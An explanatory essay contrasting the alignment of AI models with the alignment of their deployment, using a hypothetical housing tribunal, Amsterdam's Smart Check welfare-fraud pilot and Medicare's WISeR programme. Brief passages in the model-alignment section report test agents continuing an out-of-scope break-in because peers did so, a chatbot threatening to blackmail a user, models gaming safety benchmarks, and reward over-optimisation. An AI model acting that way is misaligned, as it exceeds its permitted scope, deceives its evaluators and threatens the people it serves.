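# Aligning the deployment of AI with societal goals, and how this differs from aligning models

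## Two different tasks: aligning a model and aligning its deployment

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals people want them to. People usually associate the phrase with models, which are programs, such as large language models, that have learned from data and produce text, decisions or actions. Model alignment means making a model behave as intended, including by following social and safety norms. Developers, the organisations that build models, do this mainly through training.

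Deployment alignment means arranging where people use AI, who uses it, and under what rules and incentives, so that the combined outcome serves a societal goal. A societal goal is an outcome that people seek for a whole population, such as fair welfare decisions or safe streets, rather than a rule for a single model response. Much of the work falls to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system on other people or in public space. A deployer may also be the developer, but often it has bought or rented the model.

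Other writers make similar distinctions under other names. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "upstream" safety for research into whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever its eventual use. "Downstream" safety is the older engineering practice of judging a system for the setting where it will operate, which for a self-driving car means particular roads, speed limits and weather. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, contrasts technical with sociotechnical alignment and points out that a system can faithfully carry out its operator's intentions and still deepen inequality.

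### A housing tribunal

Imagine a city tribunal that hears complaints about damp, broken heating and unsafe wiring in rented flats. A company starts offering tenants an assistant built on a language model. The assistant asks for the facts, invents nothing, gets the law right, declines to help with false claims, and writes a clear complaint. Tenants like it, and complaints rise from 200 a month to 300. The tribunal can decide only 200 a month, and a city rule requires it to hear them in order of arrival. After a year, 1,200 cases are waiting. A family whose heating fails in January waits until July for a hearing because several hundred truthful complaints about dripping taps were filed first.

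The model did nothing wrong here. The company could retrain it to turn away tenants with small problems, but those tenants have a legal right to complain and would probably go to a rival assistant. Changes outside the model look more promising. The city could hire officers or change the order-of-arrival rule, and the company could settle minor repairs with landlords before anyone files.

### How developers teach a model norms

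A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. At that stage it can produce a good, rude or dangerous answer, depending on what the prompt resembles. Developers then train it further, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists the main methods.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. In the usual version, with x for the prompt, A and B for the two responses and r for the score:

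P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's score rises further above the other. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judging with a written list of principles. A model assesses responses against these principles, and its assessments provide the training feedback.

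Before release, developers test the model on standard sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and employ "red teams" to try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests can make a model look safer than it is. In an experiment cited by Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts that describe evaluation procedures, and the models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks.

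The score r is a measurable proxy for a goal nobody can measure directly, and a model can raise its score without getting better. As Großmann notes, Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that stronger optimisation against a learned score first improved true performance and then made it worse. This problem is part of model alignment, and researchers work on it there.

A simpler limit of the formula is that r scores only one prompt and one response at a time. When developers train agents, which act over many steps, the score covers a longer series of actions, but usually still those of one system. The score doesn't include the length of the tribunal's queue. Someone comparing two draft complaints will rightly choose the clearer and more accurate one.

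*Positive Alignment* (2026) shows the same boundary from the developers' side in its catalogue of methods. It lists refusal training and content classifiers for violent content, and human feedback, cleaner data and written principles for stereotyping. For what it calls systemic harm, such as election interference, market manipulation or disruption of critical infrastructure, it instead lists policy constraints, deployment gates and monitoring. This is the paper's own classification and doesn't prove that training can't help with systemic harm.

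Model alignment is still important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them. Nobody had intended this, and training is the obvious place to fix it. In a more serious case in July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, one agent noted in its reasoning that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but went on to favour continuing, partly because its peers were doing the same. Agents more firmly disposed to stay in scope would have stopped.

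### What a deployment adds

Deploying a model involves more than prompts and responses. The deploying organisation has its own purpose, which contracts and payment reinforce. If the tribunal company earns a fee for each complaint it files, it has little reason to settle dripping taps by telephone. Its staff decide whether to read the model's output or approve it unread, and how many minutes the reading may take. Landlords may buy an assistant of their own, so that both AI systems lengthen the case file. The filing portal can fail. The city, as regulator, wrote the rule that put the family's complaint behind those about taps. The family may never have used the assistant, and may have written to the tribunal by hand instead.

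*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes requiring official authorisation for high-risk AI, modelled on airworthiness certificates. Its list overlaps with this one: the context of deployment, operational incentives, no means of overriding the system, missing logs, and harm to third parties. It describes these as properties of systems in society rather than of models, which seems right. But it concludes that safety work on models will always fail, which doesn't follow. In one of its examples, biased hiring systems, there is usually something wrong with the model as well as with the company that bought it.

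### Whose goals: direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), which also starts with hiring, separates alignment problems by whose goals count. Direct alignment holds when an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whether or not it creates externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision. Social alignment holds when the system pursues goals consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Social alignment requires somebody to weigh the externalities but not to eliminate them, so a system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having.

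Korinek and Balwit treat the use of AI as delegation, in the economist's sense. A principal hands a task to an agent, and the handover has three steps:

1. The principal identifies her own goals.
2. She conveys them to the agent.
3. The agent turns them into actions.

Conveying a goal and turning it into action can go wrong separately. In the paper's example of the first, Tim tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon", meaning his brother, but wakes his boss because his brother is in the contact list as "Jonathan". In its example of the second, Ted builds software to screen CVs and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The software picks up the bias anyway, through names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted's goal was decent but the software didn't achieve it.

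Mark, by contrast, builds a recommendation model to maximise the time and attention people give to a social network. When he learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, he carries on. This is a failure of social alignment, because the model did what he wanted but harmed everybody else.

A few pages later, Korinek and Balwit change the example so that the polarisation dismays Mark. They count this version as a failure of direct alignment, at the step of identifying the goal, because Mark chose an objective too narrow for what he cared about. The model, the feed and the polarisation are the same in both versions, so the two failures can only be told apart by knowing what the operator wanted. Likewise, if Ted had been indifferent to bias, his screener would be the same kind of failure as Mark's feed in the first version.

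Safety engineers make a similar distinction. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for treating a system as safe when it meets its intent. In system safety engineering, harm to others can come from a failed attempt to meet the intent, as with Ted, or from the intent itself, as with the first Mark, and checking a system against its specification catches only the first kind of harm.

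The first step of delegation is harder in social alignment because there is no single principal to consult and the people affected disagree. Korinek and Balwit address this by relying only on rankings of outcomes on which society broadly agrees. The operator is also harder to identify than their examples suggest. They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and acknowledge in a footnote that these may be different parties. In the tribunal story, one firm trained the model, another sells the assistant, and the tenant types the request, and the assistant could serve all three well while the family still waits.

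Direct and social alignment differ in whose goals count, while model and deployment alignment differ in what has to change. The two distinctions are independent. Ted could retrain his screener, or leave it alone and have a colleague reread the rejected applications. Society can put demands on the operator or on the software, and Korinek and Balwit want more demands on the software. A regulator can test lending software for bias more easily than it could test the habits of individual loan officers.

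### How the distinction developed

The usual starting point is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned that if people start a machine that is too fast to interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The word "we" refers to different groups in two of his examples. In one, it is the owner of a bottle factory, which runs for maximum output until unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner. In the other, it is a whole country, whose machine learns to direct a nuclear war from a war game with badly chosen rules, and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener didn't remark on the difference, and Korinek and Balwit find the same imprecise "we" and "our" in definitions of alignment from 2019 and 2020.

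By then some writers on AI policy had begun to doubt that analysts should always focus on the machine's purpose. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person does something bad with the technology, and accidents, where the system does something its makers didn't intend. In both cases, one agent could have prevented the harm by behaving better. They added a third category, structural risk, where changing any one agent's behaviour would barely change the danger. Their example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one contested reading, pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation even though the trains ran as intended.

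Their AI example is less clear-cut. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A better vision system would have made little difference. Leaving the brake on would have prevented the crash, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test it is only partly structural. The pressure on the engineers explains why they switched the brake off, and why others in their position might do the same.

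Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation to AI by how many people and systems are involved. In single/single delegation, one person, or one institution united enough to act as a person, delegates to one AI system. One person may also delegate to many systems, many people may share one system, or many people may delegate to many systems, which they call multi/multi delegation. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that single/single delegation won't last. Soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to a powerful system, they expect that outsiders will want some control over it, its creators may disagree about how to use it, buyers will want copies, and rival groups will build their own.

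Whether that calls for new technical work is a separate question, and Critch and Krueger consider both sides. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to curb the chemicals that destroy ozone, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms contributed to a sudden collapse on the American stock market. They don't predict which view will prove right, but recommend preparing for the multi/multi case anyway. Their concern was human extinction, so the framework needs some care when applied to welfare offices and traffic.

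*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, March 2024) argues that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which it will be used. One example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks people into opening a malicious link. The email itself is an ordinary message about, say, an urgent deadline. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Scanners and blocklists at the receiving end are better defences.

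Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they grant that models should refuse to produce some content, such as sexual images of children, because it is wrong in any setting. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that finding the best place takes case-by-case judgement. The exceptions each side allows show that their positions are closer than their titles suggest. The phishing argument also depends on the model having little context, whereas an agent that builds the fake web page as well as the email has direct evidence of the fraud.

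Giving the assistant more information would not solve the tribunal's problem, though. Even if the assistant could read the queue, it couldn't reorder the cases, and if it told this tenant to wait, nothing would make the next assistant do the same. Großmann makes the general claim that alignment does not compose, meaning that well-aligned systems can still form a bad collective. His paper supports this mostly by argument, and the claim still needs evidence from experiments and cases.

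### Can the two tasks come apart?

The choice of training method may settle part of the political question of which goals a model should have before anyone votes on it. One method may make some goals easy to specify and others close to impossible, while another may do the opposite. In a 2024 essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, Grietzer rejects "content indifference", the assumption that engineers can work out how to give a model any goal and political processes can then decide which one.

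Reinforcement learning, for example, works by raising a number, so it suits goals of the form "as much of this as possible". A right is harder to express that way, because it forbids doing something to a person however large the gain elsewhere. In the tribunal example, a city council might decide that urgent cases should come first, but a developer who trains a model only on comparisons between single letters can't teach it that. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) argues that organisations and institutions, in turn, shape the values that alignment methods draw on, and that an analysis focused on individuals leaves this out.

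Grietzer calls content indifference a doubtful assumption, but he has no experiment showing it is false, and he allows that someone may yet find a fully general way to point a model at a goal. One reader welcomed this part of the essay but suspected that another part, on whether AI systems must learn human values, attacks a straw man. Still, Grietzer's objection seriously weakens the idea that society can finish the technical task first and turn to the political one later. It weakens the distinction between the two tasks less, because retraining a model and rewriting a contract remain different acts, usually done by different people, even when each limits what the other can achieve.

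Grietzer is also wary of adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one, because the word "alignment" suggests that good institutions make people carry out some goal fixed in advance, when much of what institutions do is let people argue about goals. The same concern applies to deployment alignment, since people with a legitimate say in a societal goal may still dispute it.

### Four questions for a real case

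A bad outcome alone doesn't show whether people failed to align the model or its deployment. Großmann warns that if nobody specifies the intention beforehand, people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards and blame misalignment for it. Evaluators can guard against this by asking four questions.

1. What did the deployer ask the system to do? The answer should come from contracts, specifications and settings that predate the harm.
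2. Who else acted? Staff, customers, regulators, suppliers and other AI systems all belong here, as do people who could have acted and didn't.
3. Which societal goal was at stake, and did the people affected agree on it?
4. What would a better-behaved model have changed, with the contracts, the staffing and the rules left as they were?

The fourth question is the hardest, and its answer is often a matter of degree. The tribunal company could have trained its assistant to ask whether a flat had heating and to mark the complaint as urgent if it didn't. That mark would have changed nothing as long as officers had to take cases in order of arrival. Once the city dropped that rule, the mark might have got the family a hearing in January.

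## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Smart Check was a model the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wrote down what it wanted from the model before using it on anyone, and later let journalists examine the code and results, so outsiders can compare the outcome with what the city intended. The fullest history is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Most of the numbers come from a technical companion piece, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

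### Why the city wanted it

Dutch officials had a bad record with this kind of software. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and in 2021 the government resigned over it. Rotterdam suspended a welfare-fraud model after Lighthouse found it biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes a similar system for student grants, which was more likely to mark students from racialised groups and vocational colleges as "high risk". Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

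The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each application and passed anything suspicious to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may stop during an investigation. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and that the city may then have "wrongly harassed people".

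According to the city's documents, Smart Check was meant to send fewer people to investigators, find faulty applications among a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform the caseworkers. One document projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, because people who receive too much in benefits have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) presents keeping people out of debt as the real purpose. But the same early check would both save money and prevent debt, so the projection can't show which mattered more to the city.

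### What the model scored

Smart Check gave every application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, income, housing situation, number of registered addresses and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that lets staff see which data produced a score.

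A flagged application was not automatically rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such data will flag far too many applicants unless somebody corrects for the difference. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab, director of a University of Amsterdam AI lab that the city consulted, warned that the model could turn caseworkers' past mistakes about an ethnic group into a prediction that the group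 commits more fraud. Leaving nationality out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, for the same reason that leaving race out didn't fix Ted's CV screener.

### Four measures of fairness

The city wanted the model to perform equally well for different groups, but there are many ways to measure performance. Lighthouse compared four, and its figures for the first version of the model show how much the choice matters. "Innocent" here means that the application didn't deserve an investigation.

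| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Innocent people flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged, as a share of the innocent | 25.86% | 43.88% |

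The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

An invented example with two groups of 1,000 applicants each shows where the conflict comes from. In the first group, 10% of applications contain a serious error, and in the second, 20% do. In both groups, a model flags half of the applications with serious errors (equal recall), and half of its flags are correct (equal precision).

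- In the first group there are 100 true cases. The model finds 50 and wrongly flags 50 of the 900 innocent people, or 5.6%.
- In the second group there are 200 true cases. The model finds 100 and wrongly flags 100 of the 800 innocent people, or 12.5%.

The model is equally thorough and equally reliable for both groups, yet an innocent person in the second group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. With p for the share of a group whose applications contain errors, the general relation is:

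false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

If recall and precision are the same for both groups but p isn't, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model finds no true cases or never flags an innocent person. The city therefore has to choose which measures to equalise. It could limit wrong flags to 50 people in each group. If half of the flags are still correct, the model will then find only 50 of the 200 true cases in the second group, a quarter instead of a half. Or the city could flag more people in the first group until 100 innocent people were under investigation there too, which would equalise the harm but increase the total.

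Better predictions would shrink the problem. If 90% of the flags were correct, the model would wrongly flag 0.6% of the innocent in one group and 1.4% in the other. So Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. The mathematics only prevents an imperfect model from equalising all the measures at once when the groups' true error rates differ.

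Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Its officials argued that a wrongful investigation does real harm, that groups should bear this burden evenly, and that the false discovery rate is mostly about efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it doesn't necessarily protect innocent people equally. In the example, 50 wrong flags per 1,000 applicants would still be 5.6% of the innocent people in one group and 6.3% in the other. Equalising the share also wouldn't settle whether the model is legally discriminatory. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists often can't tell how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

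The invented example also assumes that somebody knows the true error rates. Lighthouse's figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating. Those labels came from the city's own staff. If staff had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, that bias would have caused part of the gap, and no fairness measure calculated from the same labels could reveal it.

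### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

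The team ran the same test on the city's caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among the cases that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among the cases that didn't, they did the reverse. The retrained model therefore learned a weaker link between suspicion and traits more common among non-Western applicants. In testing, it wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

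As a side effect, the reweighting widened the gap in the false discovery rate. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The city didn't notice this because it hadn't included parenthood in its bias analysis.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, had warned of something like this in a letter. He argued that reweighting might help migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Testing every such combination is difficult because narrower groups contain fewer cases.

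### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse reports that the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists it as April to July.

The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, though Lighthouse doesn't give an overall rate to compare with the caseworkers' 7%. Flagged applications were about as likely to deserve investigation as those the caseworkers used to pick. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often.

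The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse doesn't claim to know the cause. The mix of applicants may have been different, and chance may also have played a part. If the model flagged 15% of the 1,600 and was wrong half the time, the comparison between men and women would rest on about 120 people. Assuming equal numbers of men and women applied, a split of 66 women to 54 men would be a 22% difference, but it could easily be luck. The checking may also have affected the result, because city staff decided which of the model's flags were wrong, and women and Dutch nationals were the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged too often.

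The comparison with caseworkers is shaky too. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse is right, the finding that the model was no better than the caseworkers is based on different applicants from different periods. Lighthouse also had to rely on the city's totals because privacy law kept it from seeing individual records, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

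Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city executive responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

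### What each party wanted

The welfare department wanted to check only the people who needed checking, and Bodaar hoped to show residents that the city could do this fairly. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved the project. But De Zwart thought it was "fundamentally a bad idea", though he granted that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, including a bias test and a human rights assessment.

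The elected city council had little say in the project. Its members heard about it in March 2023, after years of development and in the same month that officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, objected that the executive was informing the council rather than asking it to vote. She wanted a political debate about what kind of profiling is justified, and wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff who could talk to people in person.

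The clearest opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent recipients' interests. City employees presented the plan to the committee in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its criticism, they reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. In March 2022 the committee wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The committee argued that using an algorithm to score everybody was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. It then withdrew from the project.

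Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the same committee with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design. This is accurate but incomplete, because the committee wanted the city to abandon the system it had helped improve. De Koning doubted that the committee would ever have agreed to the system, and attributed this to emotion and fear of another scandal.

One reply to the 3% argument is that caseworkers already read every application, so Smart Check would have taken over the first screening without bringing anyone new under suspicion. But the recipients objected to the old system too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the committee, said they had always considered it discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork recipients must file whenever their circumstances change, and officials' distrust of them.

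### Should the city score applicants at all?

A better model might have given the welfare department everything it asked for. The city could have raised the threshold, gathered more data and tested more groups. After another year, Smart Check might have flagged fewer people, more accurately and with smaller gaps between groups. Nobody knows whether that would have succeeded, but data scientists know how to work on these problems.

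None of it would have satisfied de Zwart or the Participation Council. De Zwart asks whether a government may use data about people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next, and a more accurate model doesn't answer that question. Others take positions in between. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits government systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients only under strictly defined conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it is almost impossible to completely prevent algorithms from discriminating, partly because one can only establish discrimination afterwards. She finds it hard to say whether governments should therefore stop using algorithms to detect fraud, and suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud instead.

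De Zwart suggests an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model would probably use much of the same data, and its errors might affect different groups just as unevenly. But someone flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator. The harm from Smart Check's errors depended heavily on how the city chose to act on a flag, which was a deployment decision.

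The city didn't fully control that choice either. A 2024 letter from the executive to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, explains that Dutch social security law treats every breach of the duty to provide information as fraud. The executive promised to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes, reduce fines, and shorten repayment periods for debts run up by accident. These changes would make a wrong or trivial flag less damaging, whether a model or a caseworker raised it.

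### What benefit recipients think

Recipients in Amsterdam could object through a committee, but many governments only consult public opinion. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested how well that works, using three surveys with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

The first survey had 987 American participants, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and 20% of them were claiming benefits. Each participant compared a public servant, who would take eight weeks to decide a claim, with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. They rated their preference in 36 such comparisons from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought the other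 group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants rated the AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

The second survey covered 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. This time Dong and colleagues paid participants three pence for every guess that came within five points of the other group's average. Claimants again rated the AI lower than non-claimants did, by 5.7 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were now off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' acceptance by 4.2 points. The researchers found no credible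 evidence that knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, improved the guesses. Telling some participants that claimants could appeal to a human made no statistically significant difference to their preferences. Even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, people slightly preferred the public servant.

In the third survey, 800 Americans, again about half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave accuracy slightly less weight too. So claimants may have been more reluctant in the other surveys because a quick decision attracts them less, rather than because they fear wrongful rejection more.

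These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and the respondents were Americans and Britons answering questions about hypothetical rejections, whereas Smart Check sent people in Amsterdam to investigators. The researchers stress that the surveys don't show that human officials make better decisions. But the results give governments a reason to ask recipients directly, because other people misjudge recipients' views even when paid to guess correctly. Amsterdam asked recipients and went ahead with Smart Check after they said no.

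### The pilot as a safeguard

There is a good case that the pilot served its purpose. The city measured the bias of its own caseworkers before replacing them, and tested the model without consequences before using it on live applications. It published an entry in the register and handed over its documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked. Later it ran Lighthouse's tests on records that it couldn't legally share. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement may have been the first of its kind. The city stopped when the pilot's results were bad. The reweighted model had passed the earlier test, so without a live trial the city might have introduced it for everybody.

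Applicants whom the model wrongly flagged during the pilot faced real investigations. The Algorithm Register marks the system as out of use, but the entry, last edited in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment and better selection than staff as advantages, although the pilot had contradicted both. Stopping the model also sent applicants back to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, considers the return to caseworkers itself a decision that the city avoided facing. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, when nobody had tried to correct the officials' bias systematically.

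The decision didn't turn the city against algorithms in general. A few weeks earlier, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) had told the city's audit office that giving them up entirely was neither possible nor desirable, citing the cars that scan number plates for unpaid parking. But Bodaar says the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. In its 2024 letter to the council, the city announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often people who aren't under suspicion make mistakes, which the investigation records used to train Smart Check could not show.

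## Medicare's AI review of treatment requests

The US federal government has hired private companies to screen requests for medical treatment with AI, whereas Amsterdam built and ran Smart Check itself. The government pays these companies a share of the money their refusals save.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, usually after they provide it. Private insurers run the alternative, Medicare Advantage, and routinely require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must ask before treatment whether the insurer will pay. Traditional Medicare had used prior authorization for only a few services, such as repeated non-emergency ambulance trips.

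That changed when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. "Model" here means a trial of a new payment arrangement, not an AI model. The pilot runs from January 2026 to December 2031 in six states, with one company in each. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) lists the companies as Cohere Health (Texas), Genzeon (New Jersey), Humata Health (Oklahoma), Innovaccer (Ohio), Virtix Health (Washington) and Zyter (Arizona).

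The companies review 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee surgery for arthritis, and skin substitutes, which cover wounds that won't heal. CMS left out emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

### Why Medicare wants to check

Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more by treating more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is wasteful. It also cites a calculation by Medicare's advisory commission that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on care with little or no benefit. Such care can also hurt patients, since an unnecessary operation carries the same risks as a necessary one.

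Prior authorization seems to reduce spending. Medicare later introduced it for certain outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections. Five of these services cost Medicare $51 million between July and December 2019, but only $35 million in the same months of 2023. Evaluators of the ambulance programme found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Neither result shows much about AI, and CMS itself calls the evidence for using AI in this work "nascent".

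Skin substitutes are the most striking example of suspected waste. Nationwide spending by traditional Medicare on the WISeR treatments rose from $2.4 billion in 2019 to $12.3 billion in 2024, and skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the 2024 total, according to the claims data in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that Medicare's inspector general warned of "major concerns about fraud, waste, and abuse".

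But most of that growth came from prices. The share of patients receiving skin substitutes rose by 84% over those five years, while the average price per service rose by 820%, from $2,300 to $21,200. Reviewing requests can prevent unnecessary treatments, but it doesn't lower the price of justified ones. CMS separately set a national rate of about $127 per square centimetre from January 2026, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to cut spending on skin substitutes by almost 90%, far more than KFF thinks prior authorization in six states could save.

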